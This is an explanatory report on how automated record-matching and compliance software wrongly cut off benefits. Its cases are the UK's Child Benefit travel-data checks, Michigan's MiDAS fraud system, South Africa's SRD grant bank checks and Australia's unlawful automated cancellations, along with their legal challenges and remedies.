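# Automated enforcement of access to money and benefits: how it fails, who can contest it, and when it could become hard to reverse

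## How does software come to control access to money?

In automated enforcement of access to money, governments and banks use software to help decide which benefit payments to stop, which accounts to freeze and which customers to turn away. Governments use it against fraud and error in benefits. Banks use it because fraud costs them money and the law requires them to look for criminal funds. The software ranges from a few lines of code that compare two lists to models trained on thousands of past cases. An official or bank employee often still makes the final decision, but the software selects which cases they review.

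Benefits agencies check records because they otherwise hear little from the people they pay. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. After a family claims for a newborn, HMRC may not hear from them again until the child turns 16, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Some families move abroad or split up in that time, and the payments continue.

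Computers made it cheap to look for such changes in other organisations' records. US federal programmes have used this practice, called data matching, since the Carter and Reagan administrations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026). By 1982 the government's auditors were recommending it to the Senate as a fairly low-cost way to find erroneous payments. US agencies estimated their improper payments, which include their own mistakes as well as fraud, at nearly $162 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. Recovering money is difficult and expensive, so agencies prefer to catch errors before they pay.

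### One decision from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a woman receives Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. A bank record shows £17,000 in an account under her name, and people with more than £16,000 in capital cannot get the benefit. The money belongs to her mother, whose bills she pays from the account.

The process starts with data that two organisations collected for different reasons. The benefits department holds a claimant's name, date of birth and address because she applied for benefits. The bank holds a record of her balance because she opened an account. Both records are accurate, but the trouble comes from using the bank's record to decide whose money is in the account, which the bank never asked.

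Next, software or an analyst joins the records. A shared name or a mistyped number can attach one person's record to another person's claim, and a record can be out of date. The US Privacy Act makes federal agencies plan for such errors. Before two agencies match records, they must have a written agreement that states the purpose, the expected savings, the data involved and how they will verify the results.

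That requirement now has a large exception, a four-year waiver for checks through Do Not Pay, a Treasury system that agencies use to look up payees before paying them. *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director, set the waiver's terms. Agencies must still sign a data-sharing agreement with the Treasury. According to a notice from HHS, the US health department, the waiver runs from 10 September 2025 to 10 September 2029.

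The next step is to apply a threshold. Parliament or a minister may have set it, as with the £16,000 limit, or a manager may choose it, for instance by deciding that staff will investigate the top 2% of risk scores. Loosening the threshold catches more people who are ineligible but also flags more who have done nothing wrong. Crossing it need not stop a payment by itself. Do Not Pay does not block payments automatically, according to the Congressional Research Service. A match there does not necessarily mean that the payee is ineligible, and the agency is supposed to look further.

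In the invented case, an official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) now decides whether to stop the woman's money. A 2024 version of the department's staff guidance, *Suspending Universal Credit*, allows an immediate stop when entitlement is "indisputably in doubt", such as when evidence definitely points to capital above the limit. Staff must first consider whether a stop would cause hardship. If the official takes the bank balance as definite proof, they will suspend her whole award that day, because the guidance does not permit a partial suspension.

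She learns of it from a message in her online account. The message must give the reason and list the evidence she needs to send. But when New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) began annual checks on about 330,000 people in March 2026, a fault stopped it from sending some of the emails that tell people they have a new letter, according to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026).

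The woman has 14 days to send evidence, or longer in some circumstances. She may not have the right papers, because few families write down whose money is in which account. If she does send them, she may have to wait. MSD had expected a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did, and the replies piled up unread. Because of its own backlog, MSD suspended main benefits for 2,460 people and supplementary payments for 11,990.

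If the DWP hears nothing, it closes the claim one calendar month and one day after the suspension. Under the guidance, officials should first make a final check on whether the claimant is vulnerable and, where possible, a different official should close the claim. To challenge the decision, the woman must normally ask the department within one month to reconsider it before she can appeal to a tribunal, according to *You reap what you code* (2023), the Child Poverty Action Group's study of Universal Credit.

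Banks follow a similar sequence, but they review transactions instead of claims. Monitoring software raises an alert when, for example, a large sum arrives and leaves within an hour. An analyst reviews the alert, and the bank may block the account, report the customer to the authorities and later close the account. The two processes differ most in what the person affected is told. Many countries forbid banks to tell customers that they have reported a suspicion about them, so a customer may not know what to disprove.

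### What the person can still do

Four kinds of cutoff come out of these processes, and they leave people in quite different positions.

| Cutoff | What stops | What the person keeps | Way back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspension | Benefit payments, for now | The entitlement, and usually arrears if the doubt clears | Send the evidence |
| Cancellation | The benefit itself | The right to challenge the decision | Appeal, or apply again |
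| Freeze | Use of the money in an account | Ownership of money they cannot spend or move | Satisfy the bank or authority, complain, or go to court |
| Account closure | The bank's services | Usually the balance | Complain, or find another bank |

Refusing to open a bank account for someone has much the same effect as closing their account against their wishes, and the word "debanking" covers both.

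Suspension can be harder to challenge than cancellation, even though it looks like the mildest of the four. A claimant can go unpaid for a long time without a decision to appeal. On rightsnet, a forum for UK welfare advisers, one adviser wrote in 2023 that a suspension gives a tribunal nothing to consider, because the claimant remains entitled and only the payment has stopped. The remaining legal route, according to the same discussion, is judicial review, a court challenge to the lawfulness of an official act. These are practitioners' opinions, not a ruling, but they fit the structure of the law.

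### Rules, trained models and agents

A fixed-rule system applies conditions that people wrote, such as "flag anyone with more than £16,000". Most data matching works this way. The software compares two records, and a written rule determines which differences matter. A bad rule affects everyone in the same situation, and anyone who can read the rule can find the fault.

Developers train a model by giving a program past cases, labelled by whether they turned out to be fraud. The program finds which combinations of features went with fraud, so nobody writes the condition, and it gives each new claim a risk score. The DWP was testing such a model on Universal Credit claims in 2022, according to the OECD's *DWP's AI Fraud Detection System Risks Unfair Denial of Universal Credit Benefits* (2022). A model's mistakes are hard to see in a single case, but they show up in statistics when investigators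 compare the scores with what they later found.

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to carry out a task in several steps. It might gather the records on a claim, read the claimant's letters, write a reply and close the case. It can therefore take over the work that caseworkers do in the other designs after a case is flagged. It can also make different mistakes in different cases, such as misreading a document in one and skipping a check in another.

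Many of the cutoffs that news reports attribute to "AI" came from fixed rules or data matching. The OECD's AI incident monitor includes the UK's 2025 child benefit suspensions in an entry titled *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands*, on the ground that the system "automatically tracks and flags individuals based on their travel data". The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated and states that the monitor's information does not represent its official views. The National Audit Office describes a simpler process, in which the Home Office compared claimants' details with airline records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not an automated process, then decided to suspend payments. The label affects the remedy, because retraining a model would not correct a passenger list that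 omits the journey home.

### Stopping first and asking first

An agency that doubts someone's entitlement can stop paying until the person proves it, or keep paying while it waits for proof. Stopping first limits the loss if the person isn't entitled, but it leaves an entitled person without income until the agency discovers its mistake.

DWP guidance allows staff to stop a payment before asking the claimant about it if the doubt is "indisputable". If the circumstances are merely suspicious, staff must ask first and give the claimant the usual 14 days to answer. HMRC stopped Child Benefit before asking claimants in 2025, then switched to asking first in March 2026.

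US federal law goes further for benefits. Under the Privacy Act, an agency may not suspend, reduce or end a federal benefit because of a data match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and waited for the reply period to end. That period is 30 days unless the programme has its own. If the match concerns an asset, the agency must check whether the person "actually has or had access" to it for their own use. That check would have cleared the woman with her mother's £17,000. However, an agency's data board can accept certain highly reliable benefit records without separate verification, and an agency can act at once if waiting might endanger public health or safety.

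The order matters because it can affect who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses when nobody can settle the facts. If an agency stops payment before asking for evidence, a claimant who has none gets no money. Asking first delays that outcome but does not always prevent it. A Universal Credit claimant who cannot find the documents within 14 days still faces suspension and then closure of the claim. Only a duty like the American one, which requires the agency to confirm its own information, puts the burden back on the agency.

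The UK case *RA v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2024) concerned a man who had received Universal Credit since March 2020, when the Department for Work and Pensions had relaxed its identity checks because of the pandemic. In May 2021 officials asked him for identity documents and proof of a trip abroad, and suspended his payments. A month later they "closed" his claim back to its first day and billed him £5,328.57. Judge Wright of the Upper Tribunal restored his entitlement three years after the cutoff. He held that an award stands until the department finds a legal ground for changing it, and that the rule on unanswered requests for information could end entitlement only from the date of the suspension. He added that a lack of verification does not necessarily show that something is untrue. No one had ever disputed the man's identity. The case did not involve faulty software,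 but software that turns a missed deadline into a closed claim would build in the same mistake.

### Why an accurate check can flag mostly entitled people

The number of people who would be harmed by stopping payments first depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people checked who really are ineligible. The following numbers are invented, apart from the 6.9 million claimants. Suppose 1% of these claimants are ineligible, and a check catches 90% of the ineligible and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The second column halves the base rate and keeps the check's error rates the same.

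| | 1% ineligible | 0.5% ineligible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ineligible claimants | 69,000 | 34,500 |
| Correctly flagged (90%) | 62,100 | 31,050 |
| Entitled claimants | 6,831,000 | 6,865,500 |
| Wrongly flagged (1%) | 68,310 | 68,655 |
| Share of flagged people who are entitled | 52% | 69% |

The check gives the right result for about 99% of claimants, yet more than half of the people it flags are entitled. This happens because there are far more entitled claimants than ineligible ones, so the 1% of entitled people it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of ineligible people it catches. In general, if *b* is the base rate of ineligibility, *c* the share of ineligible people the check catches and *f* the share of entitled people it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are entitled is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*].

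When the base rate halves, the number of correct flags also halves, but the number of wrong ones barely changes. A successful check can halve the base rate by itself, because each round removes ineligible people and leaves fewer for the next. The agency would have to cut wrong flags tenfold, to 0.1% of entitled claimants, to bring the entitled share in the first column down to about 10%. It is often cheaper to screen out obvious mistakes before anyone stops a payment, for example by looking for current wages from a UK employer before treating someone as an emigrant.

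Real systems produce similar proportions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 738* records a DWP algorithm for housing benefit where two-thirds of the claims flagged as high risk were legitimate. Such an algorithm can still help investigators choose which claims to check. If one claim in a hundred were wrong overall, they would find errors about 33 times as often among the flagged claims as in a random sample. But stopping payment on every flagged claim would cut off two entitled households for every ineligible one.

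### What lock-in means

Lock-in is a state in which a system, or the power of those who run it, persists because the means of changing it have become too costly or no longer exist. A system is costly to reverse when the agency could still switch it off but would have to hire caseworkers again, rebuild paper processes or let payments go unchecked for a year. It is irreversible when no court, legislature, electorate or manager still has the authority or technical means to change it, however much they are willing to spend. Evidence that reversal would be expensive does not show that it is impossible. HMRC changed its child benefit process within two to four weeks of problems emerging, so that episode is evidence of an accident, not of lock-in. If a government deliberately froze its opponents' accounts, the freeze would become irreversible only if the opponents, and everyone who might act for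 them, had lost every means of lifting it.

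## Why does comparing records cut off people who are entitled?

Two records about a person can disagree because the person lied or failed to report a change, because a record is incomplete, or because the records measure different things. Entitled people lose money when an agency assumes the person is at fault before ruling out the other explanations.

HMRC stopped Child Benefit for parents because airline data showed no flight home. Michigan accused unemployed people of fraud because their employers had reported wages for a different period from the one in their claims. South Africa's grants agency turns people away because money has passed through their bank accounts, even if the money was for someone else.

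### A missing journey home

HMRC estimates that fraud and error in Child Benefit cost £270 million in 2024-25, about 2% of spending. Unreported moves abroad are a common cause. In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office about using the passenger details that airlines must send to the government. These details show who planned to fly, including people who cancelled at the last minute, and the UK collects no border data on departures that could correct them. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office told HMRC that the data could be used to start an enquiry but not to settle where someone lived.

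In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen Child Benefit claimants and got back 4,262 who seemed to have spent at least 12 weeks abroad. Experienced staff then looked for these people in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which UK employers report wages and tax. They dropped 527 who evidently still had jobs in the UK, and another 79 for reasons such as an enquiry already under way. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It judged 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks.

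HMRC had planned to run the full rollout with experienced tax-credits staff, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Checking a payroll record takes some judgement, because a payment may be a pension or come from an international employer. HMRC decided the temporary staff could not do this check at the start, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It also lengthened the letter for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which now ran to 14 pages and asked more than 70 questions. HMRC never tested the new letter, although it believes most claimants in the rollout received it. Staff agreed both changes at a workshop in May 2025, and HMRC had put no senior official in charge of approving them.

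In another change, the Home Office accidentally searched five years of travel instead of the last 12 months. HMRC didn't notice until after the rollout had started, because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same. With the longer search, a parent could lose payments for a child because of a trip taken before the child was born.

Without the early payroll check, gaps in the travel data led directly to stopped payments. The data covered only flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry or train appeared to have stayed away. So did people who flew from Northern Ireland and came back over the land border from the Republic. HMRC's chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee in September that it had investigated 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them, or 90%, entitled (Marks, 2026). The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly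 cut child benefits to resume* describes one family flagged over a flight they didn't take because their child had a seizure at the airport.

To get their money back, claimants had to send return tickets, bank statements, a letter from a school and a summary of medical records from their doctor. A parent who had never boarded the plane had no return ticket to send. HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply.

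By October 2025 HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended payment in every one. It realised around the middle of that month that it needed to act, because more and more claimants were calling. It also tracked complaints about Child Benefit as a whole, but these had not risen. It still opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week of 20 October, the most of any week, and stopped opening them only at the end of the month.

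The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as they stood in April 2026:

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the first rollout, 14,156 people, or 59%, were either eligible or removed by the payroll check. The National Audit Office's online summary counts only the "over 8000" eligible claimants. It leaves out the 5,327 people whom the payroll check removed, who also lost payments. In the pilot, however, the 527 people whom staff found on the payroll had never missed a payment.

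The late payroll check explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Excluding the payroll removals and the open cases, HMRC found 61% of people ineligible in the pilot and 51% in the rollout. HMRC attributes the difference to a concession in the autumn that let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. If HMRC is right, some ineligible people probably kept their benefit.

The count of ineligible people may also be too high, because it includes those who never answered the letter. According to Marks, that count fell from about 9,600 in March 2026 to 9,300 in late July, as some claimants asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence. By then HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 people as eligible, and about 100 cases remained open. Earlier reports gave a higher share of wrongful suspensions because HMRC closed most of the eligible cases first. The Public Accounts Committee's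 *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), for example, cites a January figure from HMRC that over 70% had been reinstated.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, but it had originally assumed savings of £128 million for the first year. It backdated payments to the people it confirmed as eligible, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people, about £63 each.

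The second rollout began in March 2026. Staff check the payroll first, and claimants have a month to answer before HMRC suspends anything. The travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic and parents whose child was born after the absence. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed enquiries concerned ineligible people. That share may rise, because ineligible cases took longer to close in the first rollout.

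Marks expects the five-year savings to fall short of HMRC's first forecast of £350 million. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to search a longer period of travel again, this time on purpose and with a safeguard against opening enquiries about absences before the claim.

### Wages spread over the wrong weeks

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began checking new claims for unemployment benefit in October 2013. It compared the earnings claimants reported with those their employers reported. Claimants reported earnings week by week, but employers' figures were often totals for a quarter, so the agency averaged the quarterly total over the weeks to compare them.

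Averaging earnings over time can create a discrepancy between two accurate records. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. She truthfully reports no earnings for those seven weeks, and her employer truthfully reports $6,000 for the quarter. If an agency averages the $6,000 over all 13 weeks, she appears to have hidden about $462 in each week she claimed. Australia's Robodebt scheme created discrepancies in a similar way by averaging annual income.

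Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, describes a smaller mismatch. A claimant named Martin was paid every two weeks for a part-time job, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. MiDAS compared the two sets of figures and classified her case as fraud, and no staff member reviewed the finding. The state took her income tax refund, although she had collected only $2,000 in benefits.

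A mismatch in wages can show that someone was overpaid, but not that they meant to deceive. MiDAS found fraud anyway. State law set some of the penalties at 400%, according to the Associated Press (2017), so an alleged overpayment of $2,000 could bring a penalty of $8,000 on top of the repayment. The system also had trouble importing data and often accused people without all the information it needed, according to state records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

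MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud before August 2015, when the agency stopped relying on the computer alone to decide cases. The agency then reviewed its findings in stages. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts from the first stage, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the counts from the second. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the overall result.

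| Cases the agency reviewed | Number reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decided by the computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Identified by the computer, with some staff involvement (to May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| People with a fraud penalty who had not appealed (to August 2017) | Over 62,000 | About 44,000 (70%) |

The bottom row probably includes many cases from the rows above it, so the numbers should not be added together. The 93% error rate applies only to decisions that the computer made alone, though news reports often give it as the rate for all of MiDAS. Decisions involving staff had a much lower error rate, but the agency may have sent its staff different kinds of cases. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases that staff had handled, so some employees had evidently accepted the computer's arithmetic.

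A reversal means that the agency withdrew its finding of fraud, but the claimant may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. Even so, the agency refunded $20.8 million. The state auditor found in 2016 that only 8% of appeals upheld the finding of fraud, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusation, so many could not appeal in time.

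In 2015 the lawyer Jennifer Lord filed *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* for the claimants in the state courts. The state argued that they had sued too late. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, Lord feared that some people would have no remedy, because MiDAS had also searched for fraud in claims from the six years before it started. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the deadline for suing ran from the date the state took someone's money, not from the date of its notice. In 2022 it ruled that the claimants could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution.

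The case ended in a $20 million settlement after the claimants had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The school estimates that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people.

In the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, another group of claimants sued agency officials and the companies that had worked on MiDAS. They argued that the state had taken their property without giving them a fair chance to respond. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to give the officials immunity from that claim at an early stage, which let the claim go ahead but did not decide whether the officials were liable.

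### Money for someone else

The South African government created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who had no income during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month to about 8 million people. An applicant must have less than R624 a month in income or financial support, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks this automatically with the banks. If the deposits in an applicant's account total more than R624 in a month, SASSA refuses the grant for that month.

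Suppose a woman's brother sends her R800 to buy their mother's medicine, and she spends it all at the pharmacy the same day. She has nothing left to live on, but the check counts the R800 as her income. Some poor families also share one bank account, so a deposit for one person can count against another.

The data in this example were correct and up to date, unlike HMRC's travel records. The mistake was in the rule. Officials treated any money a person received as income, and the software applied that reading to everyone. Better records would not have helped the woman, because SASSA needed to know what the deposit was for, and a bank balance does not show that. In *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue that automated checks without human review will keep misjudging people who live by informal work and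 help from others.

SASSA also checks applicants against government lists of taxpayers, students with state funding and people claiming unemployment insurance. These lists can be out of date, so a former student may still appear to receive student aid. In 2021 a South African research unit estimated that old employment data could cause SASSA to reject 4.5 million of the 13 million eligible people. When a list and the bank check disagreed, SASSA relied on the bank check.

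An applicant could appeal, but the regulations did not allow new evidence, so the woman in the example could not have sent the pharmacy receipt. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the groups that challenged the system in court claim that 99% of appeals fail and that the databases wrongly exclude 33% of people.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, brought the case to the High Court in Pretoria. The National Treasury answered that a scheme of this size needs protection against fraud and mistaken payments, and that no other method measures a person's income as reliably as checking their bank account. It did not oppose a wider right of appeal, which it said would correct any wrongful refusals. It also estimated that excluding gifts, loans and similar payments from the definition of income would raise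 the cost of the grant by up to R60 billion a year.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) struck down both the database checks and the bank check as unlawful, though he accepted that the state needs safeguards and that the risk of abuse is large. He ruled that "income" means money someone receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money to which they have a legal right. He called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's own databases up to date, and he allowed new evidence on appeal. He let SASSA keep asking applicants how much money they had received, since their answers could help it tell income from other payments.

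He also found that the state had kept the bank check to pay fewer people and save money. The state estimated that more than 18.3 million people had too little to live on, but it had budgeted for 10.5 million. If his finding stands, the wrongful refusals were partly a deliberate way of rationing the grant. The evidence is partly circumstantial. When the government tightened the rules in April 2022, the number of approved applications fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. But it lowered the income limit at the same time as it gave the bank check priority, so the fall does not show how many people the bank check alone excluded.

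The state appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. At the hearing, the Treasury now warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The court had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant until March 2028 but is delaying a permanent policy on income support until the court rules.

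### What the agencies gain from checking

Agencies have good reason to keep comparing records. HMRC's only obvious alternative was to ask every family to confirm periodically that it still qualified, which would have bothered far more entitled people than the travel check did. Even the troubled first rollout found about 9,300 people whom HMRC considers ineligible. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee called the method promising but the rollout "poorly managed", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*.

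Checking too little can be expensive. During the pandemic, Michigan overpaid more than $6 billion on unemployment claims that it should have flagged for review, according to an audit reported in Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023). The state's unemployment agency also upheld 7,582 findings of fraud when it reviewed the MiDAS cases that staff had handled.

These agencies had no step between finding a mismatch and imposing a penalty. In Michigan, staff could have asked the employer for weekly wages. In South Africa, SASSA could ask applicants what a deposit was for, though with millions of applicants it would need either many more staff or some trust in the answers.

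In the UK, asking families first and giving them a month's notice before stopping Child Benefit would cost HMRC about £117 for each one-child family that turns out to be ineligible, at £27.05 a week. For the 9,300 ineligible people in the first rollout, the total would have been about £1.1 million, or £1.8 million if each had two children. HMRC could have tried to recover that money, although this is harder once a family has left the country. It estimates that the rollout saved £60 million.

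## What happens when the software does not follow the law?

A benefits agency with correct records can still cut someone off unlawfully if its software applies a rule that is not in the law. This can happen when a parliament changes the law and nobody updates the program, or when the program omits one of the ways a person can qualify. An agency can do similar harm even when the software's rules are correct, if it stops payments at a deadline before its staff have read recipients' replies.

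For more than two years, Australia's system for unemployed people cancelled payments as if the law required it, although Parliament had made cancellation optional.

### Demerits and zones

Australia pays income support to unemployed people on condition that they complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, sets the penalties for people who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and its largely automated computer system. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, decides on the heaviest penalties. Contractors called employment services providers set most people's tasks and record whether they did them.

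The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a system of demerit points and three zones.

| Zone | How a person enters it | What happens there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Everyone starts here | Missing a task without a valid reason brings a demerit and a move to the Warning Zone |
| Warning | First demerit | The provider interviews the person after three demerits, and Services Australia assesses them after five. Six months of meeting every requirement leads back to Green |
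| Penalty | Fifth demerit, if Services Australia finds the person capable of meeting the requirements | The first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third ends the payment. Three months of meeting every requirement leads back to Green |

After a cancellation, the person must wait four weeks and apply again. The main unemployment benefit usually pays between A$715.10 and A$836.50 a fortnight. At that rate, few recipients can have enough savings to cover the gap.

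### "Must" becomes "may"

Before April 2022, when a person had a third failure in the Penalty Zone, an officer at Services Australia had to decide only whether the person had a reasonable excuse, such as illness or domestic violence. If they did not, the law required the payment to end. The officer recorded the failure, and the computer cancelled the payment.

An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may". If someone had no reasonable excuse, officers now also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

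The old law was easy to program because it required cancellation if the failures were persistent and there was no reasonable excuse. The new law requires a decision about whether to cancel in those cases. The computer kept applying the old law, and the officers didn't consider whether they should cancel. Between April 2022 and July 2024, this led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but only 16% of the people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

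The agencies could have caught the problem before the bill reached Parliament. In April 2021 Services Australia asked DEWR what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not to change them, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. The lawyers had never designed it to support automated decisions.

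The government's notes give some support to DEWR's account of its intentions, because they also said the bill would not change existing practice. But the amendment gave officers a broad choice, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman judged the agencies by the law as passed.

### Why a discretion is hard to code

A fixed-rule system needs a list of conditions, but the amended law doesn't specify what an officer should consider before deciding whether to cancel a payment. A programmer could add an exception for people who attend later the same day, but someone would still have to consider anyone the exceptions don't cover. If the program cancelled those people's payments automatically, cancellation would again follow a fixed rule instead of an officer's discretion, and the programmer would have chosen its terms.

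The facts that matter may also be missing from the database. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the background information that providers recorded for Services Australia seemed minimal and generic. Between July and September 2024, 61% of Services Australia's findings that someone was not capable of meeting their requirements were due to newly disclosed information. A program that read only the file would have missed what these people told an officer. Those findings came from the assessment after the fifth demerit, but officers investigating failures in the Penalty Zone depend on records from the same providers.

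Australian courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and the Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretion. In this case, the agencies could have avoided the question by letting the software keep counting demerits but requiring an officer to choose a response before it cancelled anything. The officers would have needed training and time to make that choice.

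The government now plans to do roughly this. In December 2025 it announced A$44 million to repair the system, mostly for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026), an Australian news site.

### Why routine checks missed the error

DEWR tested whether its software matched its "business rules", the instructions that programmers work from. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not confirm that these tests also compared the software with the law. If the business rules require a cancellation and the software carries it out, a test against those rules alone will not show whether the law allowed it.

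Services Australia checked whether its decisions had support in legislation, but it believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so its checkers had no reason to question it. Another team investigated cases where customers had suffered serious harm, looking for signs such as poor administration. A cancellation that followed the normal procedure would probably not have qualified. Checking a larger sample would not have helped, because the agency handled every case the same way and no decision stood out.

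DEWR's staff did find other faults, but were slow to correct some of them. In April 2020 they discovered one that, since 2018, had kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long, and in June 2021 they found another with the same effect. Together the two faults affected 1,165 people, and DEWR did not release the corrections until August and September 2023. Those corrections caused a third fault, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people.

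DEWR did not notice the unlawful cancellations until September 2023, when external lawyers advising it on a separate issue pointed them out.

### Ten months from warning to pause

DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for legal advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk, but he concluded that it knew enough to act once it had the draft advice. A pause would have let some people who kept missing their tasks stay on the benefit for a few more months, but while the cancellations continued, people kept losing at least four weeks' income.

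DEWR did not announce the pause at the time, and it told the Ombudsman's office only in late November. In February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that another failure could end their payments. After the pause, another 45 people automatically lost their payments under a separate provision.

The 2022 amending Act also included a safeguard that might have helped. It required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, binding rules on matters such as fairness, transparency and privacy that had to include reasonable steps to check the quality of automated processes. DEWR drafted the rules in 2022 and 2023. After the public inquiry into Robodebt, the government's unlawful debt-recovery scheme, it delayed them so that they would match a government-wide policy on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the rules and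 revised them later. According to DEWR, they were still a draft in October 2026, four and a half years after Parliament required them.

### Working out who would have kept their money

DEWR began contacting the 964 people in June 2025. It decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion lawfully. Nobody had made these decisions, so DEWR's staff had to work out what an officer would have decided, in some cases three years earlier.

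By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation in 651 cases. Services Australia had paid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks' benefit. DEWR's review therefore suggests that asking the second question would have changed the result in about two-thirds of cases.

DEWR's approach avoided paying people whose benefit an officer could lawfully have cancelled, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found it unfair because all of them had lost money through an unlawful decision. People who disputed a refusal had to find old evidence, and those with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, had to claim for them separately. DEWR's first letter did not tell people when the cancellation had happened.

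In October 2026 DEWR began sending batches of invitations to claim, using its own data to find the people most likely to qualify. People without an invitation can also apply, for both financial and non-financial losses.

### The review and the restart

DEWR also hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the system's coded rules matched policy and law. Deloitte could not confirm that they did. It found that the system's logic did not match the law's intent and that the system had become increasingly unstable. The review did not cover Services Australia's systems or human decision-making, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). It therefore examined only part of the process that produced the unlawful cancellations.

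In October 2025 Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR for the quality of its final report and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review processes. It had already reissued its work with corrected citations. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) says the corrections do not affect its findings. The Ombudsman investigated separately and also found that the system did not follow the law.

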